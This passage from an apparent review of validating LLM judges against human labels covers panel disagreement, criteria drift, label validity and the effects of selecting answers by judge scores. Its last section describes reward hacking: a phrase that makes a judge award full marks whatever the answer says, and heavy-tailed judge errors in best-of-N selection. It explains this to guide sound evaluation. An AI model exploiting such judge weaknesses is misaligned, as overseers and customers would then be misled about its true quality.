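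Counting a failure only when every run flags it also makes it easier to miss real failures. If a judge catches 90% of real failures on each run, and the runs are independent, all three runs will flag only 73% of them. A random sample would contain too few real failures to measure this, so Rohlfs and colleagues wrote or generated 570 severe ones, between 12 and 79 for each evaluator, and the new versions of the evaluators caught them all. With only 12 cases, a perfect result is still compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. The team had also dropped borderline cases from this set, so this test doesn't measure how many subtler failures the evaluators now miss.

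## Whose judgement do the labels record, and does it stay the same?

Every method so far treats the panel's labels as the truth. But the company could ask customers, support staff or anonymous crowdworkers to label its 200 answers, and each group might label them differently. The same people might also give different labels a few months later.

### Two panels, the same summaries

Two panels rated all 1,600 summaries in the SummEval collection, which makes it a rare test of how much the choice of panel matters. *SummEval* (2020), the paper that introduced the collection, reports that one panel was three experts who had written about summarisation for conferences or a thesis. The other was made up of workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, who had good approval records and earned about $12 an hour. Five of these workers rated each summary. Both panels followed the same instructions,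 but their average ratings were almost uncorrelated.

Narayanan had the open model Qwen2.5-32B score the summaries, then correlated those scores with each panel's average ratings. These are the Pearson correlations:

| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with experts | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Judge with crowdworkers | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Experts with crowdworkers | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
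| One expert with the other two | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| One crowdworker with the other four | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The crowdworkers agree with one another too well for carelessness to explain the judge's low correlation with their ratings. A weak judge doesn't explain it either, since the experts predict the crowd's ratings no better than the judge does. Narayanan also tried six sizes of the same model. From the smallest to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

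Researchers often check a panel by estimating its reliability, or how closely its average ratings would match those of another panel of the same kind. For coherence, reliability was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers. A company that had hired only crowdworkers would have trusted their labels and concluded that its judge was useless.

### What the crowd agreed on

Each of 16 systems had summarised the same 100 articles, so Narayanan could work out how much of the variation in ratings goes with the system and how much with the article. The measure is

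η² = Σ_g n_g(m_g − m)² / Σ_i (y_i − m)²,

where y_i is the rating of summary i, m is the average of all the ratings, and group g has n_g summaries with an average rating of m_g. If the group determined the rating completely, η² would be 1. Even random ratings give a little more than 0, because group averages differ by luck.

| Share of variance explained | By system | By article |
|---|---|---|
| Random ratings | 0.01 | 0.06 |
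| Experts | 0.18 to 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.01 | 0.11 to 0.16 |
| Judge | 0.32 to 0.45 | 0.13 to 0.18 |

The crowd's ratings contain no detectable information about which system wrote a summary. They vary by article, so the 16 summaries of one story tend to get higher ratings than the 16 of another, perhaps because the story is more interesting or easier to follow. This variation doesn't help compare systems that all summarised the same stories. The lack of information about systems fits a result in *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025), where the experts' rankings of the systems for relevance agreed with one another much more than the crowdworkers' did.

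The article explains only a small part of what the crowdworkers agreed on, and the rest is unexplained. Narayanan ruled out summary length, which hardly correlated with the crowd's ratings. The crowd's overall impression is also an unlikely explanation, since its correlation with the experts' overall impression was only 0.07. One possibility is that a clerical error attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the right articles, which would produce much the same pattern. The reliability figures could not reveal such an error, because they compare ratings filed under the same summary.

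Narayanan tested one model family with one prompt. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two panels with two LLM judges, Gemma 3 and the newer Qwen 3.5. On coherence, consistency and relevance, the judges agreed more with the experts than with the crowd, by 0.41 to 0.97 in Krippendorff's alpha. On fluency, alpha with the experts was negative for both judges. The experts gave 86% of summaries a 5 for fluency, and the judges were far harsher, possibly because the rubric penalised formatting problems and the summaries are all in lower case.

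The result still comes from one dataset, and the two panels followed different procedures. The experts rechecked outlying scores in a second round, where they could see one another's ratings, while the crowdworkers had only one round. Before that second round, the experts agreed with one another less than the crowdworkers did (an alpha of 0.41 against 0.49). Narayanan therefore concludes that the panels are not interchangeable, without claiming that crowdworkers are worse raters. The test is hard to repeat elsewhere because only one of the 13 datasets Narayanan checked, SummEval, had what a text-by-text comparison requires, including two identifiable panels and outputs from several systems.

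Liu and colleagues recommend labels partly because they are easy to crowdsource, although their own SummEval results used experts' labels. Had they used the crowd's, AutoCalibrate would have searched for criteria that predict ratings unrelated to which system wrote the summary. Before calibrating, a company can check for this problem by having the panel rate answers from two assistants, one clearly better than the other, and seeing whether the ratings distinguish them. If they don't, the company has a good reason not to use the labels to compare assistants, though a panel that passes may still be judging the wrong quality.

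### When translators and crowdworkers disagree

Machine translation had a similar surprise five years earlier. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators re-evaluate leading systems from the 2020 WMT competition, along with some human translations. The professionals marked each error as major or minor, and the score was a weighted count. Separate groups of professionals and crowdworkers gave simple ratings from 0 to 6. These are some of the ranks for Chinese to English, where the official WMT ratings came from crowdworkers and covered nine of the ten sets of translations:

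| Translations by | Official WMT | Crowdworkers, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals, marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human translator | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DiDi NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The professionals ranked the human translations above all the machine translations, while the official ranking put the human translation last. The official ranking for this language pair correlated negatively with the ranking from marked errors. Most automatic metrics came closer to the professionals than the official human ratings did, just as Narayanan's judge came closer to SummEval's experts than the crowd did.

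Crowdworkers in the official evaluation compared each translation with a reference and did not see the Chinese original, so the raters were not the only difference. The two columns of ratings from 0 to 6 allow a fairer comparison. Across all ten sets of translations, the rank correlation between crowdworkers and professionals on that scale works out at about 0.34 for Chinese to English and 0.94 for English to German, so the choice of rater mattered much more for Chinese to English. The English–German rankings were similar, but the crowd saw smaller differences between translations. Its average ratings for the best and worst were 0.46 points apart, compared with 1.84 for the professionals. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes earlier work in which crowdworkers also rated machine translations more generously than professionals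 did, possibly because they missed subtle errors.

LLM judges do not always agree with experts, however. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), judges and medical specialists generally agreed on which tool gave the best answers but ordered the others differently. The average correlation with the specialists was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8, and a jury of several models did no better than chance. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, two judges agreed well with clinically trained raters (a kappa of 0.63 to 0.72), while lay raters hardly agreed with one another. A judge's agreement with one kind of expert is therefore weak evidence of how well it will agree with another.

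Crowdworkers can also do better when the question is narrower. *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (2019) had them check whether a summary contained particular pieces of information, rather than give it an overall score. The resulting system scores matched a detailed expert analysis of content more closely than other experts' overall ratings did. The company could ask crowdworkers whether an answer states the correct warranty period, and have its own staff judge whether the answer is acceptable.

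### Different countries and minority views

For many questions, no group has expert knowledge of the right answer, and people want different things. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated replies from up to four models at a time.

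The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 dropped four places among people in the United States, a small Llama model dropped seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of this could be chance, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. People also chose their own topics, which could affect the ratings, but Kirk and colleagues found that ratings differed even when people had asked practically the same question, such as whether God exists. The models date from 2023. The participants were all English-speaking online workers, so people worldwide probably differ more than they did.

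Pooling labels can hide such differences. Suppose 20% of the company's customers need step-by-step instructions and would reject short answers that everyone else accepts. If three randomly chosen customers label each answer, the majority will reject a short answer about 10% of the time. With five customers that falls to 6%, and with 25 it almost never happens. Adding raters is the usual remedy for noisy labels, but here it removes the minority's view from the labels. A judge calibrated to these labels will accept short answers and agree closely with the panel, but it will be wrong about those answers for one customer in five.

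Kirk and colleagues simulated a small group choosing one model for everyone. From their American sample, they repeatedly drew 100 people, picked the model those people rated highest on average, and looked at how other participants had rated it. The population as a whole did worse when only men chose than when a representative group chose. When only white people chose, the average result for the whole population was slightly better, which hid a loss for non-white participants.

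They also found that no single model suited most people. The most popular model was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with three others. If a company's customers are similarly divided, a representative panel would make the average fairer but would not remove the disagreement. The company can at least report the judge's agreement with each large group of customers separately, if it knows who gave each label and has enough labels from each group.

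### Criteria that change during grading

Even if the company chooses the right panel, the panel's standards may change as it works. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. The nine participants in their study all had experience of building products with language models. They spent up to 40 minutes using EvalGen, which picks automatic tests that match a user's grades, to evaluate a model that picked out well-known people and other entities from 100 tweets and described each entity in a sentence.

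Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, but EvalGen didn't allow this until they finished the round and started another. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most of the entities were proper nouns. One of these two admitted giving an output a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades. Another participant, unsure whether to allow names taken from hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

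Two participants graded a few outputs before writing any criteria and said this helped, but they still refined their criteria later. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because criteria depend partly on the outputs people have seen, and a new version of a system can fail in ways that nobody has considered. They single out AutoCalibrate as a method that assumes settled criteria. Liu and colleagues suggest that people could edit the fitted rubric if preferences change, but the old labels would remain.

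This was a small study of one short task, and it didn't follow anyone into regular use of the tests. Other evidence suggests the same thing, though it is also limited. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people's judgements drifted over three rounds of evaluating chatbot answers, and that they merged separate criteria into a few general impressions. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked experts to score business proposals again after about three months. 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by one. The paper does not give the number of scores, and these percentages could come from as few as eight. Changes in both directions could also be ordinary inconsistency rather than a change of standard.

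Drift is especially harmful when a company collects labels once and then treats them as fixed. Suppose 10% of the assistant's answers quote an out-of-date price but are otherwise acceptable. The panel accepts such answers for its first 100 labels, then realises that customers will complain and rejects them for the next 100. The set then has about ten of these answers marked "acceptable" and ten marked "unacceptable". If they make no other mistakes, a judge that applies the new rule perfectly and a judge that ignores prices will each agree with about 95% of the labels, so the labels cannot show which judge the company wants. If the company uses all 200 labels to correct its estimate of the share of acceptable answers, that estimate will be about five percentage points too high by the panel's current standard, however many answers the judge grades.

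### Keeping the labels up to date

The obvious remedy is to label again once the criteria have stopped changing. Shankar and colleagues compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme after reading some of the exams and then regrade the earlier ones. They suggest that evaluation tools should prompt users to do the same, but did not test this.

SummEval's second round of labelling raised agreement between the experts (alpha) from 0.41 to 0.71. However, they rechecked only scores that differed from another expert's by more than two points, and they could see the others' scores. SummEval acknowledges that this could pull scores towards the average, so the higher agreement doesn't prove that the new labels were more accurate. A company that relabels should therefore hide the old labels and include some answers that nobody disputed.

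Relabelling everything after each change takes a lot of work, so it helps to record the reason for each label and the version of the criteria used. If the panel has noted "out-of-date price" next to each rejection, a later decision to tolerate old prices affects only those answers. In Freitag and colleagues' translation study, the translators had marked individual errors, so the researchers could try counting a major error as anything from one to ten minor ones, and settle on five, without asking anyone to grade again. But if the panel was not looking for old prices when it accepted an answer, its notes won't mention them, and someone has to reread the answer.

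Written reasons also have limits. Lin and colleagues adapted a model to imitate each of nine experts, then tried adding each expert's own account of how they scored proposals. With the account added, the model matched the expert's scores less often for seven of the nine and more often for only one. This may be because the model was small or because of the single technique they used. But the experts also described their criteria after the original scoring, so they may have described a standard they had not used.

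Periodic checks can detect a change, provided the company knows what each check measures. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes an anchor set, a fixed collection of texts whose human labels never change. The company runs its judge on these texts at intervals. If the scores change, the judge has changed, perhaps because its vendor updated the model. A new version of the assistant can't affect the scores, because the anchor texts stay the same. But because the labels are fixed too, the check can't detect a change in what people want.

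To detect whether a panel has become stricter or more lenient, the same people have to relabel some old answers. Suppose they relabel 60 and change their minds on 15. If they are merely inconsistent, about as many answers should move from "acceptable" to "unacceptable" as the other way, so a split of eight to seven would be no cause for concern. A split at least as uneven as twelve to three would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, so it would suggest that the panel's standard has changed.

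Timing matters most when the company compares two versions of its assistant. If the panel labels the old version in January and the new one in June, and has become stricter since January, the new version will look worse even if it is no different from the old one. The company can avoid this by having the panel label answers from both versions in June, in random order and without knowing which version wrote each answer.

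## What do labels leave out of what people value?

A well-chosen panel can apply fixed criteria consistently and still record the wrong thing. Suppose the company's panel labels the same 200 answers twice, a month apart, and the labels match. The labels are then reliable, but they are valid only if they also measure the construct, here whether an answer serves the customer who relies on it. Chehbouni and colleagues link poor reliability to random errors and poor validity to systematic ones. Extra raters reduce only random errors. If each rater's score has a random error of 1 point and all raters share a bias of half a point, the typical error for the average of k raters is √(0.5² + 1²/k). That is 1.12 points with one rater and 0.54 with 25, and it stays above 0.5 however many raters are added.

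Measurement theory distinguishes several kinds of validity, of which these bear most on text evaluation:

- Content validity means that the labels cover everything relevant to the construct. A panel that grades warranty answers for accuracy and tone, but ignores whether a customer could follow the instructions, lacks it.
- Convergent validity means that the labels agree with another measure of the same construct. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people compared 96 pairs of conversations and preferred one in 57 of them. An LLM judge's scores for correctness favoured the same one in 41 of the 57.
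- Predictive validity means that the labels predict something observable outside the evaluation. For example, customers who received "acceptable" answers should write again about the same problem less often.

Chehbouni and colleagues point out that early studies of LLM judges relied mainly on convergent validity. This evidence is only as good as the human labels the judges were compared with.

### Which errors lower a score

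Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, examined what a single overall score reflects. Crowdworkers checked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, while others scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, written by people or by four models of the time. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

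Refusing a reasonable request had the largest negative effect. Factual errors and misstatements of the source text had much smaller effects. Harmful content and poor grammar had no measurable effect, probably because hardly any of the texts had either fault.

People may have cared about factual errors even though the errors had little effect on their scores. They may not have noticed them. The labels for factual errors were also noisier than those for refusals (agreement of 0.64 against 0.94 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure), and such noise shrinks a regression weight. Whatever the reason, a judge calibrated to these overall scores would have learned little about accuracy.

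Labels for individual qualities were also flawed, because a text's failure on one quality affected its labels for others. In some pairs, Hosking and colleagues replaced one text with the same model's answer to a different request, which made it irrelevant but no less true. Raters had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request, but they still marked the misplaced texts as having more factual errors and more self-contradictions. Apparently, once they had decided a text was bad, they found more wrong with it. In measurement theory terms, the factuality labels lacked discriminant validity, because they partly recorded a different quality. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, LLM judges have a similar weakness and often confuse fluency with relevance.

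### Errors in a confident voice

Hosking and colleagues then generated 1,500 more texts, some with a hidden instruction to sound cautious and uncertain and some with one to sound authoritative. They checked 300 of the texts themselves. These are the shares in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
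| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative texts were the most accurate according to the crowdworkers' labels but the least accurate according to the researchers'. The 300 texts covered five versions, so each of the researchers' percentages is based on about 60 texts or fewer, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be due to chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But the gap between the two groups on authoritative texts is far too large to be due to chance.

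Crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for checking two texts, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so the median worker spent less than three minutes on both. Many probably had to rely on how the text sounded.

Texts that people rated as more assertive also got higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), although better texts may simply sound more assured.

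These models are obsolete, but later work has also found that untrained raters miss things that experts see. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) looked at replies to people describing their troubles. In 48% of the conversations with a reply that experts rated as dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. The typical crowdworker made this mistake less often than 48% suggests, because the chance that at least one will make it rises with the number of crowdworkers. In another collection, crowdworkers judged that replies strongly conveyed an understanding of the person in 50% of conversations, while experts judged that they did in 20%.

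Presentation can sway LLM judges more than it sways people. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people chose between formatted and plain-prose versions of 30 answers. They picked the formatted version 57% of the time, close to an even split, while four of five LLM judges picked it almost every time. One of the two people may have been choosing at random, so this is weak evidence about human preferences.

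### Does a judge notice when the claim changes?

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose a test of validity that doesn't depend on matching a labelled set. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the construct unchanged, and alter it when an edit changes the construct. The two measures are

S = P(same verdict after an edit that preserves the construct),

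R = P(different verdict after an edit that changes the construct).

Earlier research on judges' biases mostly measured S, but neither S nor R means much without the other. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has a perfect S of 1 but an R of 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has an R of 1 but an S of 0.

The study's construct was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. One model made small edits to sentences, and a model from a different family checked that each edit had changed only what it was supposed to. Three people then read each of 478 pairs without knowing which sentence was the original, and said which one, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported. They confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to exaggerate. Seven judges from other model families then graded the sentences. Chen and colleagues chose cut-offs for turning grades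 into verdicts so that every judge had an S of at least 0.90, which made the judges' R values comparable.

On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319. The judges ignored nearly all the harmless edits, but they also ignored about two thirds of the exaggerations. The results varied by type of edit:

| Edit | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| **Exaggerates the claim** | |
| Strengthens a quantifier ("some" to "all") | 44.5% |
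| Extends the claim to a neighbouring field | 44.5% |
| Removes a condition | 37.9% |
| Turns one observation into a general truth | 35.8% |
| Widens the population | 29.9% |
| Adds an intensifier such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Removes a hedge such as "may" | 21.0% |
| **Leaves the claim unchanged** | |
| Reorders clauses | 8.4% |
| Makes the wording more formal | 5.3% |
| Changes the formatting | 2.9% |

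The judges more often detected a claim that covered more cases (0.383) than one that was only more certain (0.262). All seven judges showed this difference, though it was negligible for one.

An ordinary labelled set could easily hide this weakness. Suppose 10 of the company's 200 answers state that the warranty covers a cracked screen when the terms say only that it may. A judge that catches two of those ten and gets the other 190 answers right agrees with 96% of the labels.

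The study covers only one construct, and the judges were mostly small or cheap models. The best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an R of 0.561, so stronger models might do much better. S included only three kinds of harmless edit. Chen and colleagues had also planned to test two kinds that lengthen a sentence, but the annotators disagreed about whether the added detail changed the claim. Leaving these out may have made the value of 0.945 too high. The annotators saw both sentences side by side, whereas the judges graded sentences, and nobody measured how often people would notice the exaggerations when grading that way. According to the abstract, a request for accuracy affects the two kinds of exaggeration in opposite ways, but the paper lists that experiment as not yet done.

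### Labels that can be predicted from the surface

Chen and colleagues suggest that existing labelled sets have hidden the problem because an evaluator can match many of the labels without understanding the text. They trained simple classifiers to predict which of two answers was labelled as better, where guessing would be right half the time. One classifier used only length, another used counts of things like punctuation, digits and hedging words, and a third used short sequences of characters.

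| Labelled set | Where the labels come from | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | How the pair was built | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | How the pair was built | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How the pair was built | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench | People's votes | 67.4% |

The paper reports the range of 55% to 67% for five public sets, but only these four contain pairs. The fifth, HelpSteer2, contains human ratings of single answers, and surface features hardly predicted those ratings (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.07).

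Of the four sets with pairs, only MT-Bench records human choices, and its labels were the easiest to predict. A judge could predict two thirds of MT-Bench's votes without assessing whether the answers are correct. People may have voted for length or layout, or they may have preferred longer answers because those answers explained more. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations. The character sequences also include fragments of words, so the classifier that uses them has access to a little of the content.

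Balancing a set for length may not stop length from predicting the labels. RewardBench kept the preferred answers no longer than the rejected ones overall, to avoid rewarding length. As a result, always choosing the shorter answer is right for 59.7% of the pairs. RM-Bench, the hardest set to predict, instead shows every pair in three styles.

Before trusting an agreement figure, the company can run the same check on its own labels. Chen and colleagues define a set's validation power as

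VP = a_human − a_surface,

where a_human is how well people agree with the labels and a_surface is how well the best surface-only classifier does, both corrected for chance. If people reach 0.65 and a rule based on word count reaches 0.60, a judge's score of 0.62 says almost nothing about whether it can recognise a good answer. If the word-count rule reaches only 0.10, the same 0.62 is much better evidence.

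### An accurate label for the wrong question

Labels can also be wrong when the evaluator follows its instructions exactly. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) identifies such a mistake in earlier work by the same author. Three AI agents planned a trip together, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. The experiment tested whether errors spread when every agent reads the others' messages. An LLM judge compared each message with six facts about the trip and flagged any statement that contradicted one. Sharing messages raised the average proportion of facts flagged from 28.9% to 55.4%, so errors appeared to be spreading.

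But an agent that wrote that the booking record named Lisbon although the task specified Barcelona also got a flag, for pointing out the error. Rodrigues had three newer judges go back over 1,832 messages and distinguish wrong values that an agent asserted from those it attributed to someone else. The change in mentions of wrong values is the sum of the changes in these two:

+20.0 points (mentions) = −2.1 points (asserted) + 22.0 points (attributed), allowing for rounding.

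The 95% interval for the asserted part ran from −4.6 to +0.4, so there was no sign that sharing messages made agents adopt errors. The judges labelled 50 messages in which the other two agents had been exposed to the wrong destination. In 49, the agent attributed the wrong destination to another source, and in the other message it gave the right destination.

The original flags were fairly reliable, because the new judges largely agreed with the old one (kappa of 0.71) when Rodrigues counted every mention. A better model or a larger labelled set would not have fixed the problem, because the question was wrong. The mistakes also did not cancel out in the comparison, because agents that read one another's messages have more errors to report.

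The corrected result is provisional because it relies on LLM judges whose labels nobody has yet checked against human ones. In a later run with two Claude judges, sharing messages lowered asserted errors by 5.1 points if both judges had to agree, and raised them by 1.6 points if either was enough. Both figures are far below the original increase of 26.5 points.

Human raters can make the same mistake. If the company's form has a box for "contains a wrong warranty period", a careful rater might tick it for an answer that quotes the customer's mistaken belief to correct it.

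### What a rater cannot see

Even a rater who is asked the right question can judge an answer only from its text. Suppose an answer gives clear instructions for resetting a phone but doesn't mention that a reset deletes the customer's photos. A rater who doesn't know this will accept the answer, and the customer will find out only after the photos are gone.

An answer can affect people other than the one who asked. Advising a customer to tell the shop, falsely, that the screen arrived cracked might please the customer but harm the shop and honest customers. Other effects appear only when many people get the same advice. Telling one person to ring the helpline at nine o'clock is harmless, but telling 10,000 people would jam the line, and a rater who reads one answer at a time can't notice this.

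Raters also cannot check some facts with the material provided, such as whether a repair shop opens on Saturdays. They have to guess unless the labels include a category for such statements. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) included a "non-checkable" category when people and models marked errors in summaries. Of the models, Gemma 3 came closest to the human mix of error types, but it still used that category too rarely.

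The rater is also usually not the person who made the request. Hosking and colleagues asked people to imagine that they had sent the request and to say how happy they would be with the answer, but these people didn't have to live with the result.

### Are preferences the same as values?

Better-informed raters would solve some of these problems, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a complete and accurate record of people's preferences would leave out part of what they value.

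A preference, in the sense economists use, ranks two options but doesn't include the reason. One has to know the reason to predict how the preference extends to new cases. Suppose two customers both prefer a short answer to a long one, the first because she is in a hurry and the second because the long answer was patronising. Their labels are identical, so nobody could tell from them that the first customer may like a short, patronising answer and the second will not.

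Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as honesty and helpfulness, then weighs those standards against one another, and finally chooses. A label usually records only the choice. Even applying one standard can take work, because judging whether an answer is helpful requires working out what the customer was trying to achieve and whether the answer furthered it.

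Sometimes people can't weigh the values at stake against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. A person may find neither option better without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a small improvement to one, such as an extra £100 a year, should settle the choice, but most people would still be torn. A forced choice records a winner in such cases, and a "tie" label doesn't distinguish them from cases where the options are equally good.

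Preferences also adapt to circumstances. After years of bad service, customers may be content with answers they would reject if they had known anything better.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that aiming for informed preferences, meaning what people would prefer if they knew more and had time to think, helps when people are simply mistaken about facts. It doesn't help when someone's values change, or when their preferences have adapted to oppressive conditions, because someone then has to decide which preferences should count. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that economists who discount choices made under addiction, for instance, need an idea of what is good for people that comes from outside the preferences themselves.

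This is a strong objection to treating labels as a measure of everything people value, but a weaker one to using them for a customer-service assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters' labels are rarely personal preferences. Raters mostly judge how good something is of its kind, such as how well an answer follows instructions. In narrow tasks such as travel planning or maths homework, people are usually willing to trade one quality against another, so a single score can be adequate. The same is true of most warranty questions, but a single score may not be adequate for a general assistant that advises people on whether to leave a job or a marriage.

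If raters are applying a standard, as in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account, their labels are evidence about that standard, and the standard itself needs a separate justification. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the people it affects should negotiate and agree on it.

### Narrowing the gap

Developers can recover some of what an overall label leaves out by collecting separate labels and reasons. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from four countries marked the exact words that were wrong in a model's answers, labelled each error as cultural or linguistic, explained it and rated how serious it was. Two LLM judges proposed other errors that people might have missed, and the annotators checked them. The final set keeps only the errors that every human checker accepted, which makes the set trustworthy but excludes any real error that only one person recognised.

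Looking for particular errors may also change how people score a text overall. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, people who had just checked for errors gave overall scores that correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error than other people's scores did. Some of that is expected when the same person gives both labels. Labeling each quality separately also leaves open how to weigh the qualities when they conflict, and the list of qualities may omit one that matters.

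More time and expertise help most with checking facts. The researchers in that study found far more factual errors than the crowdworkers did. Lin and colleagues point out that experts, too, disagree about more subjective qualities.

Data on outcomes can reveal consequences that no one could see by reading the text. Hosking and colleagues suggest measuring how useful a model is in real conditions, though they did not try it. The company could give each customer one of two versions of its assistant at random, and count how many write again about the same problem within a week. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that share from 20% to 18%, it would need about 6,000 customers on each version. The experiment therefore cannot replace labels for weekly changes, but it could show whether the labels predict anything that matters to customers. The company would still have to choose the right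 outcome, because a customer who gives up and buys a new phone doesn't write again either.

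## What happens when systems are chosen or trained by the evaluator's scores?

Once the company trusts its judge, it can use the scores for more than counting acceptable answers. It can have the assistant write 100 answers to each question and send the customer the highest-scoring one, or it can train the assistant to write answers that score well. Both methods select for high scores, which an answer can get because it is good or because the judge overrates it. The judge therefore overrates the selected answers more often than ordinary ones.

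### The best of 100

Suppose the judge's score and the true quality of possible answers to a question are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6. If both are measured in standard deviations from the average, an answer with score s has an expected quality of 0.6 × s. The highest of 100 scores averages about 2.5, so the chosen answer is expected to be only about 1.5 better than average. A perfect judge would choose one about 2.5 better, so choosing by this judge's scores achieves 60% of the possible gain. With 10,000 candidates, the highest score averages about 3.9 and the chosen answer is expected to be about 2.3 better than average.

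The disappointment is greater if the company reads the score as an estimate of quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for a score that equals quality plus independent normal error:

expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

With a correlation of 0.6, 36% of the winner's lead over the average is real. The winner scores 4.2 standard deviations of quality above average, of which 1.5 is real and 2.7 is error.

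The same thing happens when the company chooses between versions of its assistant. Suppose a change makes the assistant one point worse, and the test has a standard error of one point. The test will show an improvement 16% of the time, and the apparent improvement will then average about half a point. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives this bias for systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep the one that scores best. Fresh test cases remove part of the bias, but not the part that comes from picking the highest measurement.

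Selection also makes the judge less useful for choosing among the answers that remain. Among the top-scoring 1% of answers, the scores are close together, and their correlation with quality falls from 0.6 to about 0.23. Psychometricians call this range restriction, and it is also why the reliability statistics that Zhu tested depended so heavily on the set of answers.

### When very large errors are too common

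With normal errors, more candidates always give a better winner on average, because huge errors are extremely rare. Now suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the judge give it full marks whatever else it says, and no other answer gets full marks. If the phrase has nothing to do with quality, and the company breaks ties at random, the results are:

| Candidates | Chance that at least one has the phrase | Winner's quality above average |
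|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.0 |

A random labelled set of 200 answers has an 82% chance of not containing the phrase, so the company would probably see nothing wrong with its judge.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if a text's score is its quality plus an independent error with a sufficiently heavy tail, the average quality of texts scoring above a threshold returns to the average of all texts as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high score is more likely to come from a large error than from high quality. An error is heavy-tailed if its large values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study how the expected quality of the highest-scoring text changes as the number of candidates grows,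 assuming quality has an upper limit. It approaches that limit with normal errors, levels off above the average with Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, and falls back to the average with heavy-tailed errors.

Normally distributed errors can do harm too if they are larger for bad answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-N selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. Suppose correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and an equal number of incorrect ones score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. Above a score of 4, the incorrect answers outnumber the correct ones by about 17 to 1. An assistant whose incorrect answers are sometimes very convincing could produce this pattern.

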